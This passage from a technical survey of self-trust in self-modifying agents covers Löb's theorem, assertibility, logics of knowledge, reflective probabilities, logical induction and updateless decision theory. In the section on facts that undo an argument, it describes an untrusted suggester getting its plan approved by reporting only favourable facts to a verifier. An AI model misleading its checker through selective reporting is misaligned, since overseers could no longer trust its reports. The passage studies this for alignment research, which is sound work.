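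Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives two more cases that this rule misses. An agent might prove "φ or □φ" without being able to prove either half. Each half would permit the action, but the combined statement does not. Or the agent might prove that every instance of a general statement is provable without being able to prove the general statement itself. Deleting all the boxes before deciding would let the agent act on false statements. For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it also proves 0 = 1". Without the two provability claims, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

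Weaver's own solution adds a new notion, assertibility. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which need not be a formal proof in any fixed theory. Write ■φ for "φ is assertible". The most important of his axioms are

φ → ■φ,

■(φ → ψ) → (■φ → ■ψ),

(for every n, ■φ(n)) → ■(for every n, φ(n)).

Weaver's system has no axiom for inferring φ from ■φ. Weaver also gives up excluded middle for statements containing ■, so one cannot conclude that φ is assertible from "it is not the case that φ is not assertible".

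A sentence L that reads "L is not assertible" shows why both restrictions are needed. If L held, it would be both assertible, by the first axiom, and not assertible. So L is false, and "L is false" is assertible. With excluded middle, the falsity of L would make L assertible too, and then 0 = 1 would be assertible. With a rule for inferring L from ■L, the theory itself would be inconsistent. Without excluded middle or such a rule, the reasoning stops before reaching either result.

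The last ingredient is an axiom that the theory's other axioms are assertible. The theory can then go through any proof line by line and establish that each line is assertible, so it proves, as a single sentence, that everything it can prove is assertible:

for every φ, □φ → ■φ.

Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the conclusion is ■φ, not φ. Weaver then lets the agent take any action given ■φ that it could take given φ. The agent can therefore act on a theorem displayed by another machine as if it had proved the theorem itself. It can also act on a conclusion that it knows it could reach but has not reached. If every instance of a general statement is provable, every instance is assertible, and by the third axiom the general statement is assertible too.

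This is about as close as anyone can get to the second requirement, reflectively coherent quantified belief. Weaver proves that no consistent theory satisfies it as a condition on belief if the theory includes Peano arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. All such theories have the defect of Peano arithmetic described earlier. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff credited the repaired series with this kind of coherence, but an agent in that series has it only for proofs in the theories that come after its own.

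The drawback of Weaver's approach is that the agent acts on statements it does not believe, and the safety of doing so depends on the original axioms being true. Weaver proves that if they are true, no false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency is not enough. For example, Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but adding Weaver's axioms gives a theory that proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, an agent using that theory could justify any action.

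### A successor that may think but not act

Accepting a successor's theorem is easier than giving the successor permission to act, because permission requires the parent to affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggests avoiding this by having the successor only look for proofs and report what it finds, while the parent decides what to do. A self-modifying program could follow the same rule by rewriting only the parts of its code that prove theorems. The 2011 forum discussion proposed the reverse, with an acting program that could change freely and a prover that stayed fixed.

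The restriction is a greater handicap when the agent must act quickly or take many actions. The road-builder's assistant could work out where every stone should go, but the builder would have to lay them all himself, with the arms he has now. The arrangement also never produces a full successor, so it does not address the problem of an endless line of successors.

Weaver also offers a construction for successors that do act. It uses an infinite sequence of unspecified numbers, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each larger than the next by one. The first agent takes an action when it can prove that the action makes it assertible κ₁ times over that the goal is achieved, which is written with κ₁ copies of ■ in front of the goal. Its successor needs κ₂ copies. The first agent reasons that the successor will act on a proof and that whatever the successor proves is assertible. This adds one ■ to the successor's κ₂,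 which makes κ₁, so the first agent may activate the successor. The successor can activate a third agent in the same way.

No ordinary whole numbers fit this list, because a whole number can be reduced by one only finitely many times. The theory remains consistent because any single proof mentions only finitely many of the κs, and ordinary whole numbers can satisfy any finite part of the list. Weaver admits that the construction is nonstandard and considers the two constructions by Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and their colleagues similarly nonstandard. He doubts that delegated action, as they pose the problem, has any standard solution. Fallenstein's κ is less open to this objection, since its theory is true for every ordinary value of κ, but it changes the goal from lasting safety to safety for κ steps.

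### Logics of knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach's *Löb-safe* logics approach the same difficulty from philosophy, where logicians describe what an agent knows or believes without any arithmetic. Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ". The logic known as S4 includes

Kφ → φ, the truth axiom, and

Kφ → KKφ, called positive introspection.

The other two facts that Löb's proof needs also hold, since the agent knows every theorem and can combine what it knows. Löb's theorem therefore holds for K if the language contains self-referring sentences. The truth axiom gives the theorem's assumption, Kφ → φ, for every φ, so the agent knows every statement, including 0 = 1. The truth axiom then implies that 0 = 1 is true.

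S5, the most common logic of knowledge, has negative introspection as an axiom in place of positive introspection: if the agent does not know φ, it knows that it doesn't. Ahrenbach recalls how positive introspection follows. Suppose the agent knows φ. It cannot also know that it does not know φ, because the truth axiom makes whatever it knows true. It knows that it lacks this second piece of knowledge, by negative introspection. It also knows that it would have that knowledge if it did not know φ, so it knows that it knows φ. S5 therefore becomes inconsistent in the same way as S4. The standard logic of belief, KD45, has no truth axiom, but it fails by the argument described earlier because it includes both positive introspection and the rule that the agent never believes a contradiction.

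Ahrenbach's remedy is to give up positive introspection. In one of his two logics, the agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. The other requires only that the agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ. In either logic, an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. This plausibly describes people, but it is awkward for an agent that has to examine its own reasoning.

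A more serious difficulty is that both logics keep the truth axiom and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know L. This is L itself, so L is a theorem, and the agent therefore knows L. This contradiction is a form of the knower paradox, and it does not depend on positive introspection. Ahrenbach gives models in which Löb's theorem fails to show that his logics do not yield it, but those models contain no sentence like L. Once such sentences are admitted, as he argues they should be, his account of knowledge is inconsistent too. The argument does not apply to his account of belief, which has no truth axiom.

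### How the proposals compare

The table compares the proposals with the four requirements from 2013. "For action" means the agent may act on a conclusion without believing it.

| Proposal | Indefinitely tiling trust | Coherent quantified belief | Trust in its own future conclusions | Naturalistic trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's conditional series | Yes | Only for proofs in later theories | No | Only for devices that use later theories |
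| Fallenstein's κ | Yes, for preventing something | Only if κ > 0 | With κ reduced by one | With κ reduced by one |
| Willard's theories | Not shown | Not shown | Consistency only | Consistency only |
| Box-ignoring system | No | No | For action, if it knows the number of boxes | For action, if it knows the number of boxes |
| Weaver, successor only thinks | No | For action | For action | For action |
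| Weaver, successor acts | Yes, with nonstandard numbers | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Ahrenbach's logics of belief | Not addressed | Not addressed | No | Not addressed |

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded the two constructions in their paper as technical ways round the obstacle that only partly address the underlying puzzles about rational agents. Under Herreshoff's condition, for example, the agent's trust in its successor depends on whether the number 7 codes a contradiction in set theory, which has no bearing on whether the successor reasons well. The condition keeps the theories consistent but gives the agent no better reason to rely on its successor.

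## Self-trust for agents that reason with probabilities

An agent can prove very few of the claims it depends on. It can only estimate the probability that a bridge will survive a century of storms, and if its time is limited, it must treat many questions in pure mathematics the same way. Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but these agents also lose a safeguard that proofs provide.

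### Facts that undo an argument

In Fallenstein and Soares's design, a simple verifier protects the agent from an untrusted suggester by checking the suggester's proofs. Further facts cannot invalidate a valid proof, so if the suggester proves from true axioms that a plan is better than the fallback, the plan is better, even if the suggester withholds other facts it knows.

A further fact can undo an argument that makes its conclusion only probable. Suppose a reasoner knows only that A, B and C are each either 1 or −1. It should estimate their sum at 0. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) point out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that a proof of A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1, even though B and C may both be −1. The sum would then be −1, and a valid proof would have moved a good reasoner's estimate away from the truth. A suggester that wanted a high estimate could prove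 A = 1 and leave out B and C, and the verifier would find no mistake in the proof.

The choice of facts also matters when no single fact settles the question. Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers, setting aside the known proof that it has none. They start by treating fourth powers as randomly scattered, then correct the estimate for one fact after another.

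| Fact added | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| The smallest cases contain no solution | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another, so solutions come in families | 1.4% |
| Fourth powers, and sums of two of them, are commoner at the lower end of the range in question | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers always leave a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

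Suppose an agent may carry out a plan only if this chance is below 2%. A suggester would get its plan approved if it stopped after the second correction, but not if it reported all four. The verifier can confirm every fact in the table but cannot tell whether a fifth fact would change the answer again.

To evaluate such an estimate, the verifier has to judge how the suggester chose its facts. A second suggester with opposite interests would help, since each could report what the other left out, but the verifier would still depend on the two having found everything important. The agent can no longer trust only a small checker, so it has to ask whether its reasoning as a whole is reliable.

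### Where Löb's proof breaks

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic belief. If the box in the eleven-line proof stands for "I give this a probability of at least 90%", the sentence L reads, "If I give this sentence at least 90%, Santa Claus exists." Line 6 of the proof is that an agent that believes L also believes in Santa Claus. The proof reaches this line by combining the agent's belief in the conditional that L expresses with its belief that it gives L at least 90%.

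An agent can combine two proofs without losing certainty. But an agent that assigns 90% probability to each of two beliefs may assign only 80% to what follows from them together, because the two 10% chances of error can add up. That is less than the 90% that the soundness assumption in line 7 requires.

The agent could avoid the loss if it were certain of the second belief. Line 5 would have to give it exact knowledge of its own probabilities, but a coherent reasoner can know them only approximately. If the agent assigns L a probability of exactly 90%, it may be certain that this probability is above 89.9%, but L refers to the 90% figure itself. Line 6 therefore does not follow, and the argument does not reach its conclusion about Santa Claus.

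### Knowing one's own probabilities

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, the four participants in MIRI's first workshop, gave this approximate self-knowledge a precise form in 2013. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and every pair of fractions a and b, with P standing for the system's probability:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

If the system's probability for a statement lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. For example, if it gives a conjecture a probability of 42%, it is certain that this probability lies between 41% and 43%, and also between 41.99% and 42.01%. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 42%.

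This small gap keeps self-referring sentences from causing a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "you assign me less than 30%", addressed to the system. If the system gave G less than 30%, it would be certain that it did, so it would be certain of G and give it 100%. If it gave G more than 30%, it would be certain of that too, so it would be certain that G is false and give it 0%. The system must therefore give G exactly 30%.

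The reasoning stops at 30%, because an open interval that ends at 30% does not include 30%. The system is certain that its probability for G is between 29% and 31%, and it gives a 30% chance that this probability is below 30%. Someone outside the system can see that G is false. If the principle also covered exact values, the system would be certain of this too and would have to lower its probability for G to 0%.

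The system also avoids a limit that Löb's theorem places on proof-based agents. It gives 0 = 1 a probability of 0, so by the principle it is certain that this probability is below 90%. It is therefore certain of the statement "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", yet it does not believe that 0 = 1. The corresponding statement about proofs is equivalent to the claim that the agent's own theory is consistent, which a proof-based agent cannot prove.

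The 2013 result shows that such a system exists, but its proof relies on a fixed-point theorem and gives no method for finding the probabilities. No program could compute them, because the system gives every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1 from the start. Fallenstein and Soares reported that an agent that trusts its successors on this basis can still put off pressing the button forever.

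### Unlimited foresight

Reflective oracles deal with self-reference in a similar way. Such an oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability above p?", where M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

The last rule is necessary because a program can do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Such a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite answer would always be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules permit a random answer in that case. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that one oracle can follow the rules for all programs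 at once.

A parent with such an oracle can ask whether its successor will press a switch with probability above one half, then, depending on the answer, above one quarter or three quarters. Each question halves the remaining interval, so ten questions fix the probability to within 1/1,024. Because the parent can predict its successor this way, the model leaves out the case that the Vingean principle is about, in which a parent must trust its successor without predicting what it will do. The model also assumes an oracle that no computer could imitate, because it has to answer even about programs that never finish.

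### Beliefs as market prices

A real agent has computational uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not had time to compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a person who knows a computer's program but cannot predict its output. The output may depend on a coin toss the person didn't see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Only the uncertainty about the digit is computational, because the person could resolve it by thinking for long enough.

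Standard probability theory cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard called logical induction. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day, while a slow process supplies it with proved theorems. Its probabilities work like stock prices. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If the inductor gives φ a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Roughly, the prices meet the standard if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. A trader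 is efficient if the time it takes to compute its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose a logical inductor's market kept pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents as n grew. About one digit in ten is a 7, so these shares pay 10 cents on average. A trader that sold small amounts every day would gain about 10 cents a share, and its total profit would grow without limit. The logical induction criterion rules this out, so the price has to approach 10 cents, assuming that no efficient method predicts the digits better. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes how the same criterion also leads the inductor to trust its own reasoning strongly.

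The 2016 paper includes an algorithm that meets the criterion. It works in three stages:

1. It gives each efficient trader a budget, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the trader has left.
2. It combines these traders into a single large one, built so that it would beat any market that one of them could beat.
3. On day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader's purchases and sales can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true.

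The large trader can therefore gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. Suitable prices always exist. The algorithm can raise the price of a share the trader would buy and lower the price of one it would sell. Because traders have to adjust their trades continuously as prices change, a fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that needs no further adjustment.

A logical inductor also learns about its own prices. For example, one can write a sentence for each day n that reads "on day n, my price is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. As n grows, the price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The solution resembles the one for G, but here a program can compute it.

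### Trust in later beliefs

The probability a logical inductor gives a sentence today is approximately the probability it expects, on average, to give that sentence later. It will never give a bridge a low probability of holding while expecting to give it a high one tomorrow. This is a weak form of self-trust. Suppose an agent gives a bridge a 50% chance of holding, and expects its later self to toss a fair coin and become certain, based on the result, that the bridge will or won't hold. The average of its later probabilities is also 50%, so the agent meets the condition even though its later beliefs will be worthless, because the coin carries no information about the bridge.

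The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues rules out this case. It applies to a series of sentences φₙ that a program can list efficiently:

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Ind(P_later(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[Ind(P_later(φₙ) > pₙ)].

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and P_later is its probability on some later day. 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 when the later probability is at or below pₙ and rises gradually to 1 just above it. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows".

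Ignoring the gradual switch, the formula comes to this:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If the inductor learned today that it would later give φ a probability above 95%, it would give φ at least about 95% now, even if it currently thinks φ unlikely. Suppose it sees a 20% chance of later being more than 95% confident that a bridge will hold. It must then give at least about 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% to both becoming this confident and the bridge holding. The agent with the coin-tossing successor has a 50% chance of becoming certain, so the same rule would require about 47.5%. But it has only a 25% chance of becoming certain and being right, because the coin has nothing to do with the bridge.

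This is close to trust in the narrow sense used in the 2013 requirements. The theorem requires only that the agent's later confidence be a good guide to the truth, whereas under the soundness schema everything it later proves must be true. The inductor also does not have to know in advance what it will conclude, so it satisfies the Vingean principle, unlike the agents with oracles.

The switch is gradual because an agent should not trust its later self about every sentence. For example, if the inductor learned that its later self would give at least 50% to the sentence "my later self will give this less than 50%", it should conclude that the sentence is false. An abrupt switch would make the theorem false in such cases. With a gradual switch, the inductor can give the sentence a very low probability if it learns that the later probability will be exactly 50%, and roughly 50% if it learns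 only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%.

### Trust in a theory

Logical induction also helps with the register example, where A1 could not rule out a proof that 1 + 1 = 8. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor that starts from Peano arithmetic becomes almost certain on day n, as n increases, that no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer derives a contradiction from those axioms. It therefore assigns a very low probability to a proof of 1 + 1 = 8 within that length, because Peano arithmetic easily proves that 1 + 1 ≠ 8.

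The inductor can learn to trust stronger theories in the same way, including standard set theory, as long as they are consistent. An agent with such beliefs would have some reason to rely on the proofs of a successor that uses the agent's theory or a stronger one. A1 lacks this reason because of the Löbian obstacle.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these results are unimpressive by themselves, since a program could get them by assuming every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. Such a program would keep trusting an inconsistent theory for a very long time if the theory's shortest proof of a contradiction were long. If a series of inconsistent theories can be listed efficiently, a logical inductor learns to distrust them promptly, even if finding the contradictions would take far longer.

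The inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions when proofs can be of any length. Its probability for this statement stays away from both 0 and 1, because nothing it sees excludes nonstandard numbers that might code a contradiction. It becomes confident about every length it can name but not about all lengths together, so it falls short of reflectively coherent quantified belief. For a successor that will run for a limited time, it is enough to know that no proof up to some limited length reaches a contradiction.

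### What the guarantees leave open

These guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on the speed of convergence as poor and the algorithm as impractical. Someone could replace an inductor's prices on the first million days with nonsense and it would still meet the criterion, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from a finite number of bad prices. If a parent hands over control on day 1,000 and cannot take it back, the self-trust theorem guarantees nothing about the parent's beliefs that day.

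For the same reason, the theorem gives no guarantee about any one sentence. It requires a series of similar sentences from which the inductor can learn a pattern. An agent that makes thousands of small changes to its own code may get such a series, but one that builds a single radically new successor does not.

The theorem also applies only to later prices of the same algorithm. An agent that replaces its way of forming beliefs needs a further argument for trusting the replacement, and Demski's model of two reasoners addresses this kind of question. Trust in beliefs also does not determine what an agent will do with them. The algorithm makes no decisions, not even about which questions to think about, so designers would have to add a rule for choosing actions.

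### Arguments that other arguments exist

A logical inductor learns to trust a method of reasoning from that method's track record. A good argument for a conjecture will not change the inductor's probability for it until arguments of that sort have predicted well in other cases. Christiano and colleagues want a program that can evaluate an argument on its merits. Their heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess that later arguments may change.

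These arguments treat two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. Among the numbers up to N, about one in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both hold for about one x in (ln N)², so there should be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Nobody has proved this, but most of the evidence supports it. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but that prediction has to be dropped once someone notices that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

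Christiano and colleagues ask what it would mean for an estimator of this kind to trust itself. Suppose it receives an argument showing only that a convincing argument for a large value of X exists. An estimator that trusted itself would raise its estimate of X without waiting to see the second argument. Demski's agent with the notebook is in a similar position when it knows that it once proved φ but no longer has the proof.

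Löb's theorem does not seem to forbid such a rule. The estimator treats an argument that X is large as a reason to believe it, but other reasons may outweigh that one. The estimator therefore does not have to assign a high probability to the statement "if a convincing argument that X is large exists, then X is large", which is the assumption Löb's theorem would need.

The rule could let an estimator conclude more than a logical inductor can. Standard set theory proves that, for every finite collection of its axioms, it contains a proof that the collection is consistent. An estimator that accepted the existence of these proofs as evidence would become almost sure that each collection is consistent. Since a program can list the collections, the estimator could also become almost sure that all of them are. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so the estimator would conclude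 that set theory as a whole is consistent. It would have to withdraw this conclusion if somebody later found a contradiction.

Christiano and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met even their six basic conditions, which include giving due weight to proofs and not changing an estimate when someone merely repeats an argument. They do not think anyone can usefully investigate a rule for self-trust until it is clearer how an estimator would work.

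Their own example of three numbers suggests that the rule would need care. A, B and C are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the estimate of their sum starts at 0. A proof that one of them is 1 raises the estimate to 1, and such a proof is available unless all three are −1. The sums of the eight possible combinations add up to 0, so leaving out the three −1s, whose sum is −3, gives the other seven an average of 3/7, or about 0.43. An estimator that learned only that such a proof exists should therefore raise its estimate to 0.43. It would be trusting itself too much if it raised the estimate to 1, as it would after seeing a proof about a number chosen in advance.

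## When an expected-utility maximiser has no wish to modify itself

A logical inductor makes no decisions, so it cannot prefer one version of itself to another. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues studied agents that choose actions by maximising expected utility. They proved what were, to their knowledge, the first published tiling theorems for updateless decision theory (UDT), though they describe the proofs as mathematical sketches. Under each theorem's assumptions, every action that modifies the agent has some ordinary alternative that is at least as good by the agent's own estimate, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

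### One action at a time, or the whole policy at once

Wei Dai introduced UDT in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the player for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the player 100 dollars, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid after heads.

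A player who has seen heads can only lose by paying, so causal decision theory recommends refusing. So does evidential decision theory, which picks the action that would be the best news about the outcome. But before the toss, a player who will pay expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars, and one who will refuse expects 0. A follower of either theory would therefore want to modify himself before the toss so that he pays, whereas a UDT agent pays without modification.

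Dai's theory has two versions. Both use the idea of a policy, which is a table that lists one action for every observation the agent might make. An observation here includes whatever the agent remembers. UDT 1.0 works out only the entry it needs now. On observing o, it takes the action a that maximises

E(u | I do a when I observe o),

where u is utility and E is the expected value according to the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs before it observed anything.

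Dai noticed that UDT 1.0 can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose that someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is now the second try, and asks again. The agent knows the payments throughout: 10 dollars for two greens, 5 dollars for two reds, and otherwise nothing. Let q be the probability that it gives to the other press being green, and suppose that q does not depend on what it presses now. Then

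EU(green) = 10q,

EU(red) = 5(1 − q).

Green is the better choice only if q is above one third. An agent whose prior puts q at 0.2 expects 2 dollars from green and 4 from red, so it presses red. As it expected, it does the same on the other try, and it ends up with 5 dollars instead of 10.

This agent would like to modify itself. If it could press green on the first try and wire itself to press green on the second, it would be sure of 10 dollars, but without rewiring the best it can expect is 4 dollars. This happens only because the agent can tell the two tries apart. If they looked identical, a single entry in the table would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

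Dai corrected the problem in UDT 1.1, which picks the whole table at once. It adopts the policy π that maximises

E(u | my policy is π).

The agent now compares green-green with red-red directly and chooses green-green.

### The theorem for UDT 1.1

To state a theorem about self-modification, Demski and colleagues mark some actions as self-modifying, meaning that they fix the values of certain entries in the agent's policy. Each is paired with an action that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. For example, if a robot can alter its circuits with a soldering iron, the paired action is pretending to use the iron.

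We can then remove the self-modifying actions from any policy by replacing each one with its double and writing the entries it would have forced directly into the table. Repeating this until no self-modifying action is left gives the effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour as the original.

The theorem needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In a fair world, an agent may lose utility for walking east, because it could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption like this seems unavoidable, since agents could otherwise be penalised just for not modifying their code.

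A self-modifying policy and its tidied version have the same effective policy, so by Policy Fairness they are equally good. The agent therefore never has to modify itself to get the best result it can foresee.

"Equally good" allows ties, and the theorem does not determine how the agent breaks them. Builders who want the agent to keep its code would have to add a rule against modifications that bring no gain.

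The result also holds whatever the agent wants. If Policy Fairness holds for a utility function u, it also holds for −u, because changing the sign of two equal numbers leaves them equal. So neither an agent that wants to build a road nor one that wants to destroy it has any wish to modify itself. The result also holds however mistaken the agent's prior is, because E is an average over what the agent expects. People deciding whether to run such an agent therefore need separate grounds for approving of its goal and its prior.

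Demski and colleagues also find the theorem unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so it never has to rely on a later decision it has not yet worked out. The calculation also grows very quickly with the number of possible observations. With 30 observations and two actions for each, UDT 1.1 must compare 2³⁰ policies, about a billion, whereas UDT 1.0 compares two actions each time it acts. No powerful agent could plan all its decisions in advance this way, and the Vingean principle requires a theory of trust to cover agents that can't.

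### Trust by reasoning about one's own procedure

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean principle better, because it makes each choice while still uncertain about the others. But in the button game it has good reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude cases like this.

Demski and colleagues first do this with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good as the agent's action in the same place. The agent that presses red twice violates this, because pressing green twice is the better policy, but each green press looks worse than a red one. The proof is quick once Policy Fairness is added. The tidied version of the agent's policy is as good as the original, so each of its actions must look at least as good as the action it replaces, even when that action is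 a self-modification.

They reject this proof as an account of trust because the agent trusts itself only through what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about what the agent knows of its own reasoning.

The road-builder can illustrate it. On Monday he lays either stone or gravel. On Tuesday he will choose one of 1,000 routes. If someone names a route, he can estimate how much road he would finish, but he has not compared all the routes. The best combination, though he does not know this yet, is stone on Monday and route 617 on Tuesday, which would give 12 metres. On Monday he could also lay gravel and rewire himself to take route 5 on Tuesday. The theorem has five assumptions:

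- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes exactly one entry in the policy, for some other observation, and the new entry is an ordinary action. The rewiring fixes Tuesday's route and does nothing else.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its harmless double, on the supposition that the agent will make the forced choice anyway. Laying gravel and fixing route 5 is worth the same as laying gravel and pretending to rewire, if he is going to take route 5 in any case.
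- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0. The builder knows that on Tuesday he will take whichever route has the highest expected utility, but he need not know which one that is.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination. This excludes the builder's version of the button game.
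- Faith in Joint Argmax: suppose the builder assumes only that on Tuesday he will take the route from the best combination, whichever that is. With the best choice for Monday, he must then expect at least as much road as the best combination would give. ("Argmax" is the mathematician's word for the option that gives the highest value.)

The proof compares, step by step, the rewiring with the best ordinary action. In this example, gravel and route 5 would give 7 metres, and stone and route 5 would give 8.

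| What the builder evaluates on Monday | Expected metres | Reason for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Lay gravel and rewire himself to take route 5 | 7 | Starting point |
| Lay gravel, given that he will take route 5 | 7 | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| The best ordinary work, given that he will take route 5 | 8 | Stone is better than gravel |
| The best ordinary work, with the best route for it | 12 | Route 617 is better than route 5 |
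| The best ordinary work, given that he will take the route from the best combination, whichever it is | At least 12 | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| The best ordinary work, given that he will take the route that looks best by itself | The same | Action Coordination |
| The best ordinary work, with nothing assumed about Tuesday | The same | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The expected value never falls from one row to the next, so rewiring cannot be better than the best ordinary action, even if it fixes the ideal route. Laying stone and fixing route 617 is worth 12 metres, no more than he expects from laying stone and leaving Tuesday alone.

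In the proof, the builder reasons from a general description of how he decides, as the Vingean principle requires, and does not need to know that he will take route 617. This is the main advance over the other theorems.

An appendix to the paper proves a variant with a stricter form of Action Coordination, in which learning the agent's choice for one observation must never change the best choice for another. The button game violates this condition even for an agent that is sure it will press green both times. If that agent learned that its other press was red, it would do better to press red too.

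### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

The proof relies heavily on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. The builder need not know which route he will choose, but he must not underestimate how good it will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They say the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

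Suppose the builder falls slightly short of it. When he thinks of Tuesday's route only as "the best of the thousand", he expects 11.6 metres, without knowing its exact value. Then someone offers to wire him to take route 617. He evaluates that route, gets 12 metres, and accepts. He would have chosen route 617 on Tuesday anyway, so the rewiring gains him nothing. He prefers it because he is comparing the exact value of route 617 with his estimate for a best route he hasn't yet identified.

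A limited reasoner will often be in this position. The assumption also allows overconfidence, because it sets only a lower bound on what the agent expects. If the builder wrongly believed that Tuesday's comparison would find a 20-metre route, he would satisfy the assumption and turn down a rewiring that might have helped him.

Faith in Joint Argmax plays the same role as the soundness schema did for agents that rely on proofs. It lets the agent infer from "my later self will have judged this best" that "this will be as good as the best". Löb's theorem does not rule out this inference, which is progress. But the 2025 theorem assumes the inference and does not show how an agent could be justified in making it.

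The assumption also nests one expectation inside another, because the agent has to estimate what follows from its own estimates. Demski and colleagues think that building on the 2013 reflection principle would improve the proof, though no computer could run the resulting agent.

Earlier attempts to prove tiling for logical inductors ran into the same problem. In one result, a logical inductor comes to expect that its own choices over a fixed number of steps will do at least as well as a rival program's. The proof works only if the inductor can calculate the rival's moves in advance, so it does not cover a rival as capable as the inductor itself.

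*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (Diffractor, 2018) allows a much wider range of modifications than the 2025 theorem. At each step, the agent outputs an action and any program from a large set to make the next choice. One of the paper's assumptions closely resembles Faith in Joint Argmax. Under this assumption, if the agent is in fact going to take action 4, it must expect the same from "I take an action" as from "I take action 4".

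A guessing game shows how this assumption can fail. An agent picks heads or tails and wins 1 dollar if a perfect predictor has guessed wrong, which never happens. Suppose the agent learns by recalculating each past round with its choice switched and the prediction unchanged. Each time, it finds that the other choice would have won. It comes to expect 50 cents from heads and 50 cents from tails, but nothing from "whichever I pick". An agent that instead calculates what to expect given that it makes a particular choice expects nothing in all three cases, so it meets the assumption.

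Diffractor's proof also assumes that the agent can copy its rivals' moves. Suppose the agent earns a reward for performing a dance but is unsure of the steps, and another program knows them. If the agent can compute that program's next move, it can make the move itself and keep its own way of deciding. If it can't, it may have good reason to turn itself into the other program, even in a fair world. The assumption would usually fail for an agent considering a successor much faster than itself.

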